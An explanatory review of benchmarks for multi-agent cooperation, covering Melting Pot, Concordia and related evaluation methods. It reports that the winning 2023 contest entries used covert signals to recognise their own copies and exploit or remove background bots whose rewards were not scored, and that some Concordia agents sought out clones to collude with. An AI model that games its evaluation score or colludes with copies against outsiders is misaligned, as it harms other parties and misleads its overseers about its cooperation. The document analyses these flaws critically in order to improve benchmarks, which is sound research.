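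One drawback of Nash averaging is that its weights depend on which agents are compared and can jump after a small change in the scores. It also gives the most weight to the tasks where agents score worst. In the prisoner's dilemma example, every candidate does worst with the defector, so the defector would get all the weight and always defecting would win. Someone who expects to meet mostly reciprocators would have good reason to reject that ranking, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may disagree with the weights.

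Two later papers extend the approach. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers ratings that don't change when duplicates are added in games with many players and mixed interests, which earlier extensions of Nash averaging didn't guarantee. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate table of comparisons for each context, so the equilibrium can change with the context.

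### Coverage and the partners that agents will meet

Melting Pot's designers rely on a broad range of scenarios. Leibo and colleagues wanted to cover every type of strategic situation that researchers commonly study, though they left out communication, turn-based games and games involving physics. Agapiou and colleagues aimed for a "maximally diverse" set of incentives. They also published detailed results, so anyone who expects to meet many free riders can give more weight to the scenarios that include them.

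This is a good answer to complaints about equal weights, but reweighting can't show how agents would do with a kind of partner missing from the suite. Readers also need to know which partners to expect. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, point out that nobody can know this exactly in advance, because people change their behaviour once they start working with the agent.

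Perhaps it is enough for the bots to be similar to the real partners. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, work out how much this guarantees. Suppose that in every situation the differences between the bots' action probabilities and the real partners' add up to less than $\epsilon$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, with rewards of at most $r$ per step, the focal per-capita return with the real partners then differs from the return with the bots by less than

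$$\frac{\epsilon\,T^2\,r}{2}.$$

A Clean Up episode has 1,000 steps and at most one apple per step. To guarantee a difference of less than 50 apples, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0001, so the real partners must behave almost exactly like the bots. The actual difference may be far smaller than this worst case, but researchers would have to measure it.

### Average return beside exploitability

A high average score can hide a serious weakness, so *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports two numbers rather than the average alone. Players face 43 bots from two programming competitions held in the early 2000s, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Some bots are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and another that follows the digits of pi. Others try to predict their opponent's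 next move.

The population return is a player's average result against a randomly chosen bot. Exploitability is the most that any opponent could win from the player. Searching all possible opponents is too expensive, so the researchers mainly use the largest win by any of the 43 bots. If $G(x,y)$ is what $x$ can expect to win from $y$ in a match, the combined score of player $\pi$ is

$$\frac{1}{43}\sum_{b} G(\pi,b) \;-\; \max_{b} G(b,\pi).$$

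Some of the results were:

| Player | Population return | Exploitability by the bots | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of one competition | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot, winner of the other | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, an agent trained with the bots | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Phasenbott, a competition entry | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
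| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |

PopRL beats Iocainebot on average return but not on the combined score. Phasenbott beats Chinchilla on return but falls well behind it when exploitability is included. Exploitability isn't enough by itself, because no opponent can expect to beat random play (its measured exploitability of 9.3 is mostly noise), yet random play wins nothing from the bot that always plays rock.

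The combined score again depends on how its parts are weighted. Lanctot and colleagues give a point of exploitability the same weight as a point of return, and say that other applications may need a different balance. Playing against the 43 bots also leaves some weaknesses unexposed. When the researchers trained learning agents to beat each bot, the agents won 420.3 points on average, while the best opponent among the bots won 316.1.

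PopRL had trained with the same opponents it was tested against, which Melting Pot's rules would forbid. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an agent on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different choices of the ten. The agent won 120 to 130 points per match from the unfamiliar bots, compared with about 220 for an agent that trained and played with all 43.

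Exploitability works well in rock-paper-scissors because every opponent wants to win. In a cooperative game, the most damaging partner may be a saboteur. Knott and colleagues give the example of an Overcooked partner who stands at the delivery counter so that nobody can serve soup. Every agent would score zero with this partner, so the test couldn't tell them apart.

### Partners that call for different responses

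*ZSC-Eval*, the toolkit that trains bots by rewarding events, chooses its test partners by what they require of an agent. For each candidate bot, it trains a best response, an agent that does as well as possible with that bot. It then counts what each best response does in an episode and selects the bots whose best responses differ most.

The toolkit measures the variety by multiplying the corresponding counts for each pair of best responses and adding up the products. It puts the sums in a matrix and calculates the determinant, which is zero if two best responses are identical.

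In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to both the cooperator and the defector is to defect ten times. The best response to the reciprocator is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round. Counting cooperations and defections gives $(0,10)$, $(0,10)$ and $(9,1)$. The determinants for two possible pairs of bots are

$$\begin{vmatrix}100 & 100\\ 100 & 100\end{vmatrix} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{vmatrix}100 & 10\\ 10 & 82\end{vmatrix} = 8100.$$

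The cooperator and the defector together add no variety, so the method would pair the reciprocator with either of them. That choice changes the ranking by average payoff. Always defecting beats tit-for-tat 3.2 to 3.0 if the reciprocator is paired with the cooperator, but loses 1.95 to 1.2 if it is paired with the defector.

*ZSC-Eval* also scores agents differently. It divides the agent's return with each partner by the best response's return with that partner, so easy partners don't dominate the average. The best possible results in the example are 5, 1 and 3.2 points per round. With this score, tit-for-tat beats always defecting whichever bot stays, by 0.77 to 0.72 or by 0.92 to 0.72. With all three bots, they tie at 0.81. (The toolkit is designed for games in which partners share a reward, so this example only shows how the arithmetic works.)

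The researchers compared five training methods in Overcooked, using four kinds of partner. In one kitchen, Counter Circuit, the rankings were:

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bots selected by best response | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Models of human players | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

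COLE ranks first with self-play agents as test partners and fourth with people, while HSP does the opposite. The selected bots produce the same ranking as people. In the other kitchen with human results, the rankings from the selected bots and the human models each have a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The evidence is limited to two kitchens and five methods, but it shows that the choice of partners can reverse a ranking.

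The selected bots are all reasonably cooperative because each also earns the game's own reward. This prevents sabotage but also excludes the free riders and exploiters that Melting Pot uses.

### The worst case and regret

If nobody knows which partners to expect, another option is to judge agents by their worst result. Villin and colleagues follow Melting Pot's protocol but report two further measures beside the average. For a policy $\pi$ in scenario $\sigma$, let $U(\pi,\sigma)$ be the focal per-capita return and $U^*(\sigma)$ the highest return that any policy could achieve there. Then

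$$U_{\min} = \min_{\sigma} U(\pi,\sigma), \qquad R_{\max} = \max_{\sigma}\,\big[\,U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi,\sigma)\,\big].$$

$U_{\min}$ is the worst-case return. The difference in square brackets is the regret, the reward that the policy missed, so $R_{\max}$ is the worst-case regret. Regret is useful when no policy can earn anything in one of the scenarios, because the worst-case return is then zero for every policy, but the scenario adds no regret.

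Duplicates don't affect either measure, because a second copy of a bot can't change a minimum or a maximum. But a single bot can decide the ranking. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat has a worst-case regret of 2.0 points per round, because it never exploits the cooperator, while always defecting has a worst-case regret of 1.8. Removing the cooperator lowers tit-for-tat's regret to 0.2 and leaves the other at 1.8, which reverses the ranking. The designer no longer has to choose weights, but still has to decide which partners to include.

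Villin and colleagues trained agents for each measure in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 4 points instead of 3. They tested them with 512 randomly varied versions of the training bots, and the results in total points were:

| Training aim | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Highest worst-case return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
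| Lowest worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random play | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

The agent trained for the worst-case return has the best average and the best worst case, but far more regret than random play. It mostly defects, and Villin and colleagues include a scenario in which an agent plays its own copy, as in Melting Pot's universalization mode. Two copies that always defect earn 3 points each, while two cooperators would earn 12. The 9-point difference matches the agent's regret of 9.00.

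The researchers also tested agents in Melting Pot's own scenarios for two kitchens, where the agent trained for the worst-case return did best on all three measures, averaging 273.8. DeepMind's three 2022 agents had averaged between 78.6 and 102.3, although they had trained under different conditions. Their order also depends on the measure. V-MPO had the lowest average but the highest worst-case return, 36.1.

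Regret takes a lot of computation because it requires an estimate of the best possible return in every scenario. Villin and colleagues trained a separate agent for ten million steps for each scenario, and suspect that poor estimates limited the performance of their regret-trained agents. Melting Pot's exploiters could provide ready-made estimates, except in scenarios where the exploiters failed.

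A search for the worst partner also needs a limit on which partners it can choose, or it will find the saboteur at the delivery counter. *ROTATE* (2025) trains agents with partners that maximise regret but must be competent, meaning a suitable teammate could do well with them.

*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes testing agents in Melting Pot and Overcooked and reporting several measures of cooperation side by side: their initial success with new partners, their improvement after a few games and their results across different pairings. The proposal doesn't yet include experiments.

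### Unit tests for behaviour

Programmers often use unit tests to check whether a program gives the right output in one specific case. Knott and colleagues apply the idea to Overcooked. They think of an awkward situation, turn it into a precise starting position, and specify what the agent must do within a time limit. They then watch trained agents and play with them to find further weaknesses to test.

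Their suite has ten types of test in three groups:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup may be sitting on a counter, for example, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Unusual partners.** The agent may be blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and should move out of the way.
- **Unusual partners that the agent must remember.** A partner may stand still or move at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over its work.

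Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because small details can change a trained agent's behaviour. The researchers run the tests 50 times and report how often the agent succeeds.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers ran a hand-designed planning agent, which passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with unusual partners and 75% of those requiring memory.

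Training methods sometimes ranked differently on the unit tests than on average reward. Starting training games from positions in recorded human play improved the unit test results. But it didn't change the average reward with held-out partners for agents trained with imitations of human players, and it lowered that reward for agents trained with planning-based human models.

By contrast, training with a mixture of both kinds of partner, rather than with imitations alone, raised the average reward substantially but left the unit test results about the same. Knott and colleagues think the reward probably rose because the held-out partners were the same kind of mixture. If so, the average reward depended much more than the unit test results on how closely the training partners resembled the held-out ones.

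A failed unit test also shows what went wrong, whereas a low return may have many causes. But the method only works when the right action is obvious, and the researchers discarded situations in which it wasn't. Social dilemmas often have no obvious right action. For example, if three players refuse to clean the river, it isn't clear whether a fourth should clean it for them or hold out in the hope that they will help.

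### Human-like partners behind a server

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed testing Hanabi agents with a held-out pool of varied partners and expressed hope that standard pools would follow. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) provided such a pool, based on human play, in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained models to imitate players in over 147,000 games from a Hanabi website, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalized departures from human style. Imitation alone was too fragile, as teams of three imitators scored zero in about 71% of games, compared with 0.27% after reinforcement learning.

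The researchers keep the four finished partners on their own server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. They can train on 3,079 published human games, but not with the test partners. This arrangement makes that rule difficult to break, whereas Melting Pot's bots are public and its protocol relies on its users not to train with them.

With two players, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, averaged 21.04 out of 25. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 9.91 when its prompt explained the human players' conventions. With three players, DeepSeek-R1 came first with 14.62. However, the comparison included no three-player version of the off-belief agent, and the language model was tested in only 100 games.

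The choice between mean and median can also change the ranking. In the two-player game, an agent trained with a population of self-play agents had a mean score of 14.01 and a median of 16. The other-play agent had a slightly lower mean, 13.91, but a higher median, 19. Three mistakes end a game with a score of zero, so an agent that usually coordinates well but sometimes fails completely has a higher median than mean.

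The partners resemble people in several ways. In the two-player game, their most likely move matches the human player's 63% of the time, and they give hints about as often as people do. But the human games all come from players who use one community's conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that these conventions allow many styles of play, but haven't yet tested the partners in games with people.

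## What the 2023 contest showed about the score

Agents' rankings depend on the choice of partners and on how much effort people put into raising the score. In 2023, a public contest offered prizes for the highest scores in Melting Pot. The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs that recognized one another and treated other players as outsiders.

### Four games and 51 new scenarios

Google DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation organized the contest for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. More than 600 people in over 100 teams competed for $10,000. Teams had to submit a population for each of four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory: Rooms.

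In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms. They claim walls by touching them or using a claiming beam, and earn rewards from the walls they have claimed. A second beam destroys walls and removes players for the rest of the episode. Everyone can do well by staying in their own room, but a player who breaks out can take over the neighbours' walls.

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could see | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
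|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | Bots, code and scores | 73 | 8 |
| Practice (ten days) | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | Scores only | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out ones | Nothing until the results | 23 | 8 |

The original rule, as Leibo and colleagues state it, gives a training method access to the substrate but not to the bots. The contest relaxed this rule by letting teams use the 22 public scenarios however they liked, including for training. One team put the public bots into its training games, but dropped them because they slowed training and didn't help much. The final scenarios had the same kinds of bots in new numbers and mixtures, so the teams knew roughly what to expect.

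AIcrowd had announced that the practice phase would use new scenarios resembling those in the final test, but according to Trivedi and colleagues, it used 12 of the final 51, three from each game. Although the agents never trained with the bots in those scenarios, teams had ten days to change their entries in response to scores on almost a quarter of the final test.

AIcrowd ranked the teams by averaging their normalized scores within each game and then across the four games. A score could exceed 1, so one excellent game could make up for three mediocre ones. For example, an entry that scored 3.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 would average 1.25 and beat an entry that scored 1.2 in every game, although the second entry did better in three of the four games.

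Chance had little effect on the ranking. The teams' 95% confidence intervals barely overlapped, and the order stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues left out the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of the episodes, though the scores were then much closer.

### From coping with strangers to cooperative intelligence

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues proposed the focal per-capita return to test how a learning algorithm performs in a new social situation. They expected good agents to need trust, generosity and forgiveness, but also stubbornness and deception. On this view, a high score can come from cooperating with the other players or from outwitting them.

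The contest report makes a stronger claim. "Thus Melting Pot measures cooperative intelligence," Trivedi and colleagues write in its abstract, on the grounds that populations do well when their members are good at finding ways to cooperate, both with each other and with strangers. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many other agents. For a training method $F$, they measure it as

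$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}\big(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S\big)\,dP(S).$$

Here $F(\mathcal{M})$ is the population that the method produces for substrate $\mathcal{M}$, $\bar{R}$ is its focal per-capita return in scenario $S$, and $P$ gives each scenario its weight.

The verbal definition includes social welfare, the total return of all the players, but the formula averages only the focal players' returns. The organizers accounted for welfare by choosing scenarios in which agents can pursue their own goals and promote welfare at the same time. The Cooperative AI Foundation went further in its announcement of the event, *Cooperative AI Contest*, and told entrants that agents must cooperate to attain a high return.

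A high score shows that an agent cooperated only if cooperation is the only way to earn a high return. In one of the public scenarios, focal players play the Prisoner's Dilemma among bots that cooperate unconditionally. A focal player can do well there by cooperating, but can do better by defecting.

### How the winning agents recognized one another

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game. All its focal agents in a game followed the same program, so each could predict what the others would do at the start of an episode. The contest allowed agents to communicate only through their visible actions, which the team used as signals.

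In Territory, every Marlshmallows agent opens with a fixed routine of turning and firing the claiming beam. If a neighbour does something else, the agent classifies it as a bot. An agent can typically see only four of the other eight players at first, so agents that first meet later greet each other by firing the claiming beam when they come into view. Focal agents use this beam only to greet new players, and each has only eight others to greet, so an agent that sees a player fire it more than eight times classifies that player as a bot.

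The agents then claim any walls that are free or belong to bots. They start looking beyond their own rooms at step 70, or earlier if a bot comes in. They avoid squares that a bot could hit, keep track of when it last fired, and attack during the delay before it can fire again.

In Clean Up, the agents line up along the western wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest only eat. A cleaner goes to the orchard if it has seen no pollution for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the river. That number is two for one cleaner and three for the other, which makes them less likely to leave together. An agent that did not reach the wall in time also becomes a cleaner.

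The Marlshmallows agents are identical and assign the jobs after the episode has begun, as the protocol allows. This solves the problem of a fixed division of labour, in which random draws could produce a team without cleaners. But the agents rely on a private convention like the "locker room agreement" that ad hoc teamwork was meant to exclude. An agent can learn from the signal which players share its program, but not whether the others are willing to cooperate.

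Other teams had similar ideas. Two of them built in signals, and a third considered treating bots differently:

- **monkey_king** also lined its agents up in Clean Up, at step 30, and assigned jobs according to how many teammates there were.
- **rookie** had its agents in Territory paint only the middle of each wall at first. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to turn themselves blue, an unpopular colour, but the team had confused the codes for red and blue and did poorly in that game.
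- **MeltingTeam** thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal players and defect against bots. It couldn't find a way to tell them apart from the images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody.

The advantage that MeltingTeam was looking for is easy to calculate. In one scenario of the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma game, six focal players join two bots that always cooperate. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns nothing. If every player meets each of the other seven equally often, the average points per encounter are:

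| Focal players' rule | Each focal player | Each bot | Sum over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 24.0 |
| Cooperate with each other, defect against bots | 3.29 | 0.43 | 20.6 |
| Defect against everyone | 1.86 | 0.43 | 12.0 |

Focal agents that tell bots from teammates score about a tenth higher, and the bots lose most of their reward. Leibo and colleagues anticipated this when they described the scenario, advising the focal population to defect against the unfamiliar cooperators but to identify them carefully, so as not to defect against one another. DeepMind's agents evidently didn't learn to do so. The reward-sharing agents earned between 11.9 and 13.8 in this scenario and the selfish ones 10.7 or 10.8, which is the order one would expect from agents that treat everyone alike.

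The winning program doesn't make this distinction in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents prefer the red resources, which stand for defection, and then confront the nearest available player. This may be why the overall winner was rated worst in that game when Trivedi and colleagues estimated separate abilities for eight entries.

### High scores and poor returns for the bots

Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of the focal players and the bots in the top 12 entries. Entries whose focal players earned high returns often left the bots with low ones, and the problem was particularly severe with hand-written programs. Images from one Territory episode show two focal agents removing the only bot and then sharing its territory, which the researchers call anti-social.

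Low returns for the bots are imperfect evidence of harm. In two of the four public Territory scenarios, the bots are aggressors, so shooting them is self-defence. In the other two, the bots do nothing, so an agent that attacks them can't be defending itself. Averages over all the scenarios mix these cases. The researchers could tell that some of the low returns came from coordinated attacks because they also watched recordings of the games.

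The designers had once recommended something very similar. In the 2021 game Territory: Open, which has no separate rooms, one bot runs around claiming land and seldom shoots. Leibo and colleagues write that the right response is often to remove it early, so that the focal players can divide the land fairly. Several of the same researchers later helped write the contest report. By then the score was supposed to measure cooperation, so this kind of act counted as a fault.

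Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest.

1. **Hand-written programs overfit to the focal score more than trained agents did.** The organizers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and hadn't allowed for people who would program it in. An agent trained only with its own population never meets an outsider, so it has no reason to learn the distinction. A programmer who has read the rules knows that outsiders will come and that their rewards won't count.
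2. **Scores for each game should have decided the ranking.** The top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. The organizers also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones.
3. **Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged anti-social behaviour better than the focal score alone.**

Melting Pot is supposed to compare training methods, but Marlshmallows won with programs made by people who studied four games, watched the scores and adjusted the rules. Their success is good evidence that people could work out these games, but little evidence of how well any learning algorithm handles strangers.

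### Which abilities the scores reflect

Tešić and colleagues reanalysed 26 entries to find out which abilities the high scores reflected. Trivedi and colleagues had labelled each of the 51 final scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. An entry that does well in scenarios that need reciprocity probably has that ability, while one whose score drops there probably lacks it.

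The labels for partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios as one another, and so did those for teaching and sanctioning, so the researchers kept one label from each group. They also dropped labels that weren't associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor (being in the minority), time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

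They then fitted a statistical model to each entry, using scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over blocks of five episodes. The predicted score in test $i$ is a product with one factor for each demand $j$:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big].$$

If the scenario has demand $j$, then $\delta_{ij} = 1$ and the factor is $\theta_j$, the entry's estimated ability to meet that demand. Otherwise $\delta_{ij} = 0$ and the factor is $\rho$, called the base chance. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't fully compensate for weakness in another.

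The higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance. Their abilities showed no such consistent pattern, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The differences in base chance look small, but in a scenario with none of the seven demands the model multiplies $\rho$ by itself seven times. Putting the published estimates for four entries into the formula gives these predicted scores:

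| Entry | Base chance | No demands | Visitor only | Reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 (the winner) | 0.837 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Team 2 | 0.853 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Team 3 | 0.827 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Team 8 | 0.791 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The winner is well ahead of Team 8 in scenarios with no demands, but slightly behind it in scenarios that demand only reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. They also found a high base chance in several trained entries, so the pattern isn't limited to hand-written programs.

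The winner also had an exceptionally high estimated ability as a visitor, 0.974. This complicates the picture, because visitors depend heavily on strangers. But the estimate measures how well an agent does when it is in the minority, which is a circumstance rather than a prosocial ability, and a visitor can succeed by exploiting its hosts.

The labels are the weak point of the analysis. Some apply to only a few scenarios, which makes their estimates imprecise, and the model can't separate teaching from sanctioning, or ostracism from partner choice. A scenario with "no demands" may have had one of the labels the researchers dropped, such as defence or flexibility, so a high base chance could partly reflect those abilities.

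The model also leaves out which game each scenario came from, so an entry that excelled at one game with few labels would appear to have a high base chance. For some entries, the labels predicted the scores poorly, and the researchers interpreted the abilities only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation. The reanalysis supports the suspicion that high scores didn't require much cooperation, but it can't show how much of any team's score came from exploiting the bots.

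### When taking advantage of others counts as success

A deeper objection concerns the scenarios themselves, and better labels wouldn't remove it. In Clean Up, focal players who join four altruistic bots get the highest score by eating while the bots clean. In Chicken, according to Leibo and colleagues, a visitor among seven doves should play hawk. Giving the highest scores for taking advantage of cooperative partners seems a strange way to measure cooperation.

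Melting Pot's designers describe the skill differently. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the altruist scenario penalizes agents that don't notice when their cleaning isn't needed. No fixed habit, generous or selfish, does well in all the Clean Up scenarios. Together, the scenarios test whether agents can adapt their behavior to their partners.

In three of the contest's six public Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the bots cooperate until a partner has defected a certain number of times, then defect for the rest of the episode. An agent that exploits everyone will soon be surrounded by defectors. To do well, an agent has to recognize which players will retaliate.

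This is a good defence of the 2021 claim, because recognizing who will retaliate is part of coping with a new social situation. It is a less convincing defence of the claim about cooperative intelligence, because an agent can understand its partners well and still cooperate only while defecting would be punished. For bots that retaliate, Leibo and colleagues suggest cooperating until near the end of the episode, then defecting when there is no time left for revenge.

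By the contest's own definition, whether exploitation is a failure depends on what it does to the total:

- **Clean Up with altruists.** Agapiou and colleagues say that eating is the only way for the focal players to maximize social welfare, since the bots already do the cleaning and rarely eat. Extra cleaning would waste apples without helping anybody.
- **Chicken with doves.** Two doves earn 3 points each. A hawk who meets a dove earns 5 and leaves the dove with 2, so the total rises from 6 to 7, although the bot loses a point.
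- **The Prisoner's Dilemma with cooperators.** Defecting raises the focal score but, as noted earlier, lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4.

The first two cases look bad but are compatible with the definition, at least if welfare means the sum of everyone's rewards. The third contradicts it, because the agent with the higher score promoted social welfare less. Coins has the same problem. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player scores highest by taking coins of both colours, even though the partner loses more than the player gains.

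The defence also doesn't cover agents that recognize each other by a signal. The Marlshmallows agents in Territory don't have to watch how a stranger behaves before deciding how to treat it. They target even a bot that stays in its room and bothers nobody, because it doesn't give the signal.

### Which remedies would help

Ranking teams game by game would stop a specialist from winning by doing well in only one or two games, but a population that exploited the bots in all four would still come first. More varied scenarios would make it harder to prepare for particular bots, though exploitation would remain the best strategy wherever the bots didn't retaliate. The clearer and less overlapping labels proposed by Tešić and colleagues would help researchers see where an entry's points came from, without changing who wins.

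Only the third lesson, adding measures of welfare, addresses the objection directly. None of the contest's four games is zero-sum, so the organizers could have reported total return alongside the focal score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, total return would have ranked the agents that cooperate with everyone above those that single out the bots, 24.0 to 20.6.

The result would still depend on how welfare is defined. Trivedi and colleagues chose the sum for simplicity and mention alternatives, including Rawlsian welfare, which is the reward of the worst-off player. By that standard, playing hawk against a dove is a failure, because it lowers the smaller of the two rewards from 3 to 2. Scoring by the bots' average return would also penalize the hawk, but it would penalize agents that defend themselves from aggressors too.

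Even these measures could miss the attacks in Territory. A bot that does nothing claims few or no walls, so removing it hardly changes its return, and the total return may rise when the attackers take over its room. Perolat and colleagues' measure of peace, the average number of players still in the game, would fall. The organizers planned to apply what they had learned in a successor contest for language-model agents, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes.

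## The Concordia contest: the protocol moved to language agents

In 2024, many of the people behind the 2023 Melting Pot contest organized another one for agents built on language models. These agents haggled over fruit, planned strikes and negotiated alliances in English. *The Concordia Contest*, the organizers' proposal, describes the event as building on the 2023 contest, and twelve of the eighteen main authors of the results paper also co-wrote the 2023 report. The organizers kept most of Melting Pot's structure but changed the settings as well as the partners, which makes the results harder to interpret.

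### A game master made from a language model

Concordia, the software behind the contest, simulates social situations in text. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took the idea of a game master from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, where one player describes the world and decides what happens when the others act. In Concordia, a language model does this job.

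At each step, an agent reads an observation and writes what it wants to do, such as offering a merchant three coins for some apples. The game master decides whether the action is possible and what happens as a result, settles any conflict with other agents' actions, and tells each agent what it can now observe. Designers can have the game master track quantities such as each agent's money, so that agents can't spend coins they don't have. Designers can write such rules in ordinary code or leave them to the language model, as Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*.

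Each agent is a language model with software around it. The software stores everything the agent observes in a long-term memory. Components draw on this memory to write short texts, such as the agent's current plan or its answer to the question "What kind of person am I?" The agent's next action $a_t$ is then a sample from the model's possible replies:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f(\mathbf{z}_t)).$$

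Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the set of texts at step $t$, $f$ combines them into a prompt, and $p$ is the language model. Two agents that use the same model can behave quite differently if their components use different questions.

A player in Melting Pot can influence a free rider only through its actions, while a player in Concordia can also try to persuade one by talking to it.

### What the organizers kept

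In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues kept Melting Pot's separation of the substrate from the background population, along with its resident and visitor modes. They based the bots on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested the final versions on 14 held-out ones.

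All the scenarios came from five substrates. The last column lists the abilities that the organizers expected each one to require:

| Substrate | What the players do | Expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then choose moves in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some may be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
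| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | Negotiate a defensive alliance between two villages | Persuasion, negotiation |

Each team submitted a single agent, so copies of it filled all the focal seats. A resident scenario was therefore similar to Melting Pot's universalization mode with a few outsiders added, except that each copy had its own memories, personality and social position. The contestants didn't know these details in advance.

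At least two teams tried to use the copies, as the 2023 winners had. Secret AIgent looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found likely colluders. Both ranked below a ready-made agent the organizers had entered as a baseline.

### What they changed

Teams now wrote only scaffolding, the software around the model, and every entry ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The organizers also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These rules kept wealthier teams from winning with a bigger model, so the contest compared scaffolds rather than models.

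Smith and colleagues list Gemma 2 as the only model needed to reproduce the experiments, so the bots and the game master evidently ran on it too. An agent's partners therefore had unfamiliar instructions but used the same model as the agent. If copies of Gemma tend to understand each other's phrasing or make the same mistakes, the contest wouldn't test how an agent copes with a partner that doesn't.

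The Concordia organizers also varied the time and place of each story and the number of players, whereas Leibo and colleagues had changed only the bots. They describe contestants as working behind a "veil of ignorance", because nobody could tailor an agent to the situations or the people it would meet.

The last change was a final round in which the best agents played with one another, as in Axelrod's tournaments, so their partners now included agents that other people had designed to win.

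### Two definitions of the score

In Smith and colleagues' protocol, an agent's score is the share of players in the scenario, including bots, who act cooperatively. The designers decide beforehand which actions count as cooperative, so they don't have to compare one player's welfare with another's.

The appendix describes a different calculation, in which a language model gave each agent a return based on events in the simulation and the organizers used these individual returns to assign cooperation scores. The Cooperative AI Foundation had likewise announced that it would rank entries by average returns.

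The published results are consistent with the appendix. Smith and colleagues rescaled the raw scores using the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in each scenario, and replaced any score of minus infinity with the minimum. A share would not need this rescaling because it would already lie between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical strike shows how much the two scores can differ. One focal worker joins five bots. Anyone who works earns a wage of 2, and if at least four of the six strike, everyone gets a raise worth 3.

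| Bots on strike | If the focal worker strikes | If the focal worker works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Return 3, share 100% | Return 5, share 83% |
| 3 | Return 3, share 67% | Return 2, share 50% |
| 0 | Return 0, share 17% | Return 2, share 0% |

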